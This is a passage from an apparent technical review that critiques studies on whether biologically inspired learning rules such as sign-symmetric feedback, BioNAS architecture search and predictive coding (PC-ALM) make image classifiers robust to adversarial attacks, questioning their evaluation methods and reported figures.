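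The reported numbers are also doubtful. Berriche and colleagues write that they attacked 5,000 images per dataset, but all 48 clean accuracies and the gap of 71.88 points are multiples of 1/32. The batch size was 32, so each figure probably comes from a single batch. With 32 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. Accuracy under attack is also sometimes higher than clean accuracy. AlexNet fine-tuned with backpropagation scores 62.5% on clean MS COCO images and 68.7% under HopSkipJump, so the two figures must come from different images. The claim that sign-symmetric fine-tuning preserves clean accuracy therefore also needs a larger test.

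### An architecture search over learning rules

*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, 2025) presents BioNAS, a method in which a program chooses different learning rules for different layers of a network. At the start of the search, every connection in the network contains all the candidate operations, such as convolutions of different sizes. Each operation is paired with a learning rule, which in the main version is either feedback alignment or a sign-symmetric variant. The program mixes the outputs of these pairs in adjustable shares. It alternates between training the network's weights on one set of images and adjusting the shares on another, then keeps the operation and rule with the largest share on each connection. The search took 1.37 days on one GPU, after which the chosen network was trained from scratch for 600 epochs.

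The resulting network classified 95.16% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 97.0% for a network found by the same search method and trained by backpropagation. On ImageNet, the accuracies were 60.51% and 73.3%. The choice of rule for each layer mattered little. When Hamzaoui and Baghdadi assigned the rules at random, CIFAR-10 accuracy was between 92.78% and 94.88%. A version that included Hebbian and predictive-coding layers reached 81.92%.

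BioNAS is one of the few networks with a biologically inspired learning rule that are accurate enough on CIFAR-10 for a robustness test to be informative. The table compares it with versions of ResNet-56 and gives the results in per cent. APGD is one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack, run here for 50 steps. For the transfer attack, Hamzaoui and Baghdadi used a model from RobustBench to make FGSM examples. The attacks in the last three columns use perturbations of up to 8/255.

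| Network in Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's tests | Clean | APGD | Square | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, backpropagation | 92.0 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-56, uSF | 91.6 | 0.0 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-56, frSF | 89.8 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| ResNet-56, brSF | 89.8 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 44.4 |
| ResNet-56, feedback alignment | 65.8 | 33.6 | 34.6 | 25.0 |
| BioNAS | 95.2 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

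BioNAS's 67.0% under APGD would be outstanding for a network without adversarial training, but this white-box attack must have missed many adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did more damage than APGD, and a single FGSM step computed on another model did even more. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi took their feedback layers from BioTorch and mention no attack that restores the true weights, so APGD probably followed the altered feedback here too.

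The real robust accuracy is likely to be far below 53.5%, because both black-box attacks were weak. The ordinary ResNet-56 had a robust accuracy of 0% under APGD but 51.6% under Square Attack. Square Attack left BioNAS with 62% of its clean accuracy and the ordinary network with 56%. This difference is small, and the two networks also differ in architecture and training.

Hamzaoui and Baghdadi also report 61.1% accuracy under FGSM and 60.6% under PGD at ε = 0.35, and compare these favourably with an earlier architecture search tested at 8/255. The PGD settings make this comparison unusable. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.08, far less than the stated budget. The attack also began at a random point within that budget, which alone adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2. In tests by Cekic and colleagues, an ordinary VGG-16 kept only 26.6% accuracy with half as much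 noise. It is hard to believe that BioNAS kept 60.6% under such conditions, so the actual budget may have been smaller than stated.

According to the appendix, mixed rules disrupt the gradient signals, so the attacker faces "a moving target". That may fairly describe the updates during training, but once training ends, the forward weights are fixed and the true gradient no longer depends on which rules produced them.

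One gradient-free result strongly favours BioNAS. When an attack changed five pixels by any amount, BioNAS classified 84.9% of images correctly, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary ResNet-56. However, BioNAS was trained with cutout, which blanks out a square patch covering up to a quarter of each training image. A network trained this way may well tolerate five wrong pixels whatever its learning rules. To separate the effect of the learning rules from that of cutout, Hamzaoui and Baghdadi could train the BioNAS architecture by backpropagation with the same augmentation and attack both versions through their true weights.

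### Predictive coding in deep networks

Predictive coding has also been difficult to scale to deep networks, because the error signal weakens as it spreads from the output to the earlier layers. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, Seely and Gould (2026) addressed this with a method called PC-ALM. It gives each layer a second variable, λ, that adds up the layer's prediction errors while the network settles and feeds them back into the layer's activity.

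In the earlier example with two weights of 0.5, ordinary predictive coding settled with the hidden activity at 0.8, which is 0.3 above its prediction. It raised the first weight by 0.3η, while backpropagation would have raised it by 0.375η. If the error of 0.3 is added to λ and the network settles again, the activity drops to 0.56. Adding the new error of 0.06 raises λ to 0.36. After another round, the activity is 0.512 and λ is 0.372. The activity is returning toward 0.5, its value in an ordinary forward pass, and λ is approaching 0.375, backpropagation's error signal. PC-ALM itself updates λ after every small settling step instead of waiting for the network to settle, but in linear networks with stable settings it ends at the same point.

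Seely and Gould trained fully connected networks with up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. PC-ALM matched backpropagation when it took twice as many settling steps as there were layers. In one network with 64 layers of 32 neurons, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST after one epoch was 61.7% with predictive coding, 75.2% with PC-ALM and 76.2% with backpropagation. On colour photographs, PC-ALM was still much less accurate than backpropagation. With ResNet-18, predictive coding, PC-ALM and backpropagation reached 55.93%, 74.18% and 90.44% on CIFAR-10, and 12.00%, 19.72% and 44.93% on Tiny ImageNet.

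PC-ALM also takes a lot of computation. The ResNet-18 runs used 96 settling steps per update. By the same count as before, that comes to 194 forward passes per image, about seven times as many as ten-step TRADES training uses. The method still sends errors through transposed weights. Seely and Gould report no adversarial tests.

In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) instead stacked networks that each learn to predict their own future input from video, and blocked gradients from passing between levels of the stack. Each level can contain several convolutional blocks and still uses backpropagation internally, so learning is local only in that errors don't cross between levels.

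They mainly compared the networks' internal activity with human brain scans. Their principal model matched the scans significantly better than two standard image classifiers in seven of 14 comparisons and never significantly worse. But the standard classifiers were better at recognising actions in short videos. On the easier of two datasets, the best standard classifier reached 92.1% and the best new network 85.4%. On the harder one, where a simple linear classifier was applied to the networks' activity, the best standard classifier reached 10.2% and the best new network 4.4%.

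Gütlin and colleagues do not test adversarial robustness, and a network's similarity to brain scans does not show that it is robust. One of the standard classifiers in their comparison was a ResNet-50, which resembles brain activity well enough to serve as a common reference model. Yet Guo and colleagues found that units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times more sensitive to perturbations than the monkey neurons they attacked.

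### Approaching backpropagation's gradient

On ImageNet, the rules that come closest to backpropagation's accuracy also tend to produce updates similar to backpropagation's. Weight mirrors learn the forward weights, and sign-symmetric feedback keeps their signs. PC-ALM improves on predictive coding by moving its updates towards the exact gradient. The changes that make a rule work on larger problems also remove much of its difference from backpropagation, which makes it harder to argue that a biological rule will be robust because of that difference.

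If a learning rule's updates matched backpropagation's exactly, the trained network would be no more robust than one trained with backpropagation. If the updates are only approximately the same, the outcome is less certain, because small differences could still lead training to different weights. But different weights alone don't make a network robust. Two backpropagation runs from different random starts also end with different weights, and both networks are vulnerable.

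The best evidence comes from Hamzaoui and Baghdadi's ResNet-56 networks. All three sign-symmetric versions were almost as accurate as the backpropagation version, but had 0.0% accuracy under APGD at 8/255. Even if the attack followed the altered feedback, the adversarial examples it found still fool the networks. This contradicts the idea that sign-symmetric feedback makes networks robust in general. The networks of Berriche and colleagues may have seemed robust because the altered feedback pointed a five-step attack in the wrong direction.

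PC-ALM offers a way to study the question more gradually. Seely and Gould describe a variant in which λ slowly leaks away:

λ ← (1 − κ)λ + αr

Here r is the layer's prediction error and α sets how quickly λ grows. The updates approach those of backpropagation when κ is close to 0 and those of ordinary predictive coding when κ is large compared with α. Researchers could train the same network at several values of κ and compare robust accuracy using standard AutoAttack, which would work on all the trained networks. The comparison should use wide, shallow networks, in which predictive coding matches backpropagation, so that differences in clean accuracy do not obscure the result.
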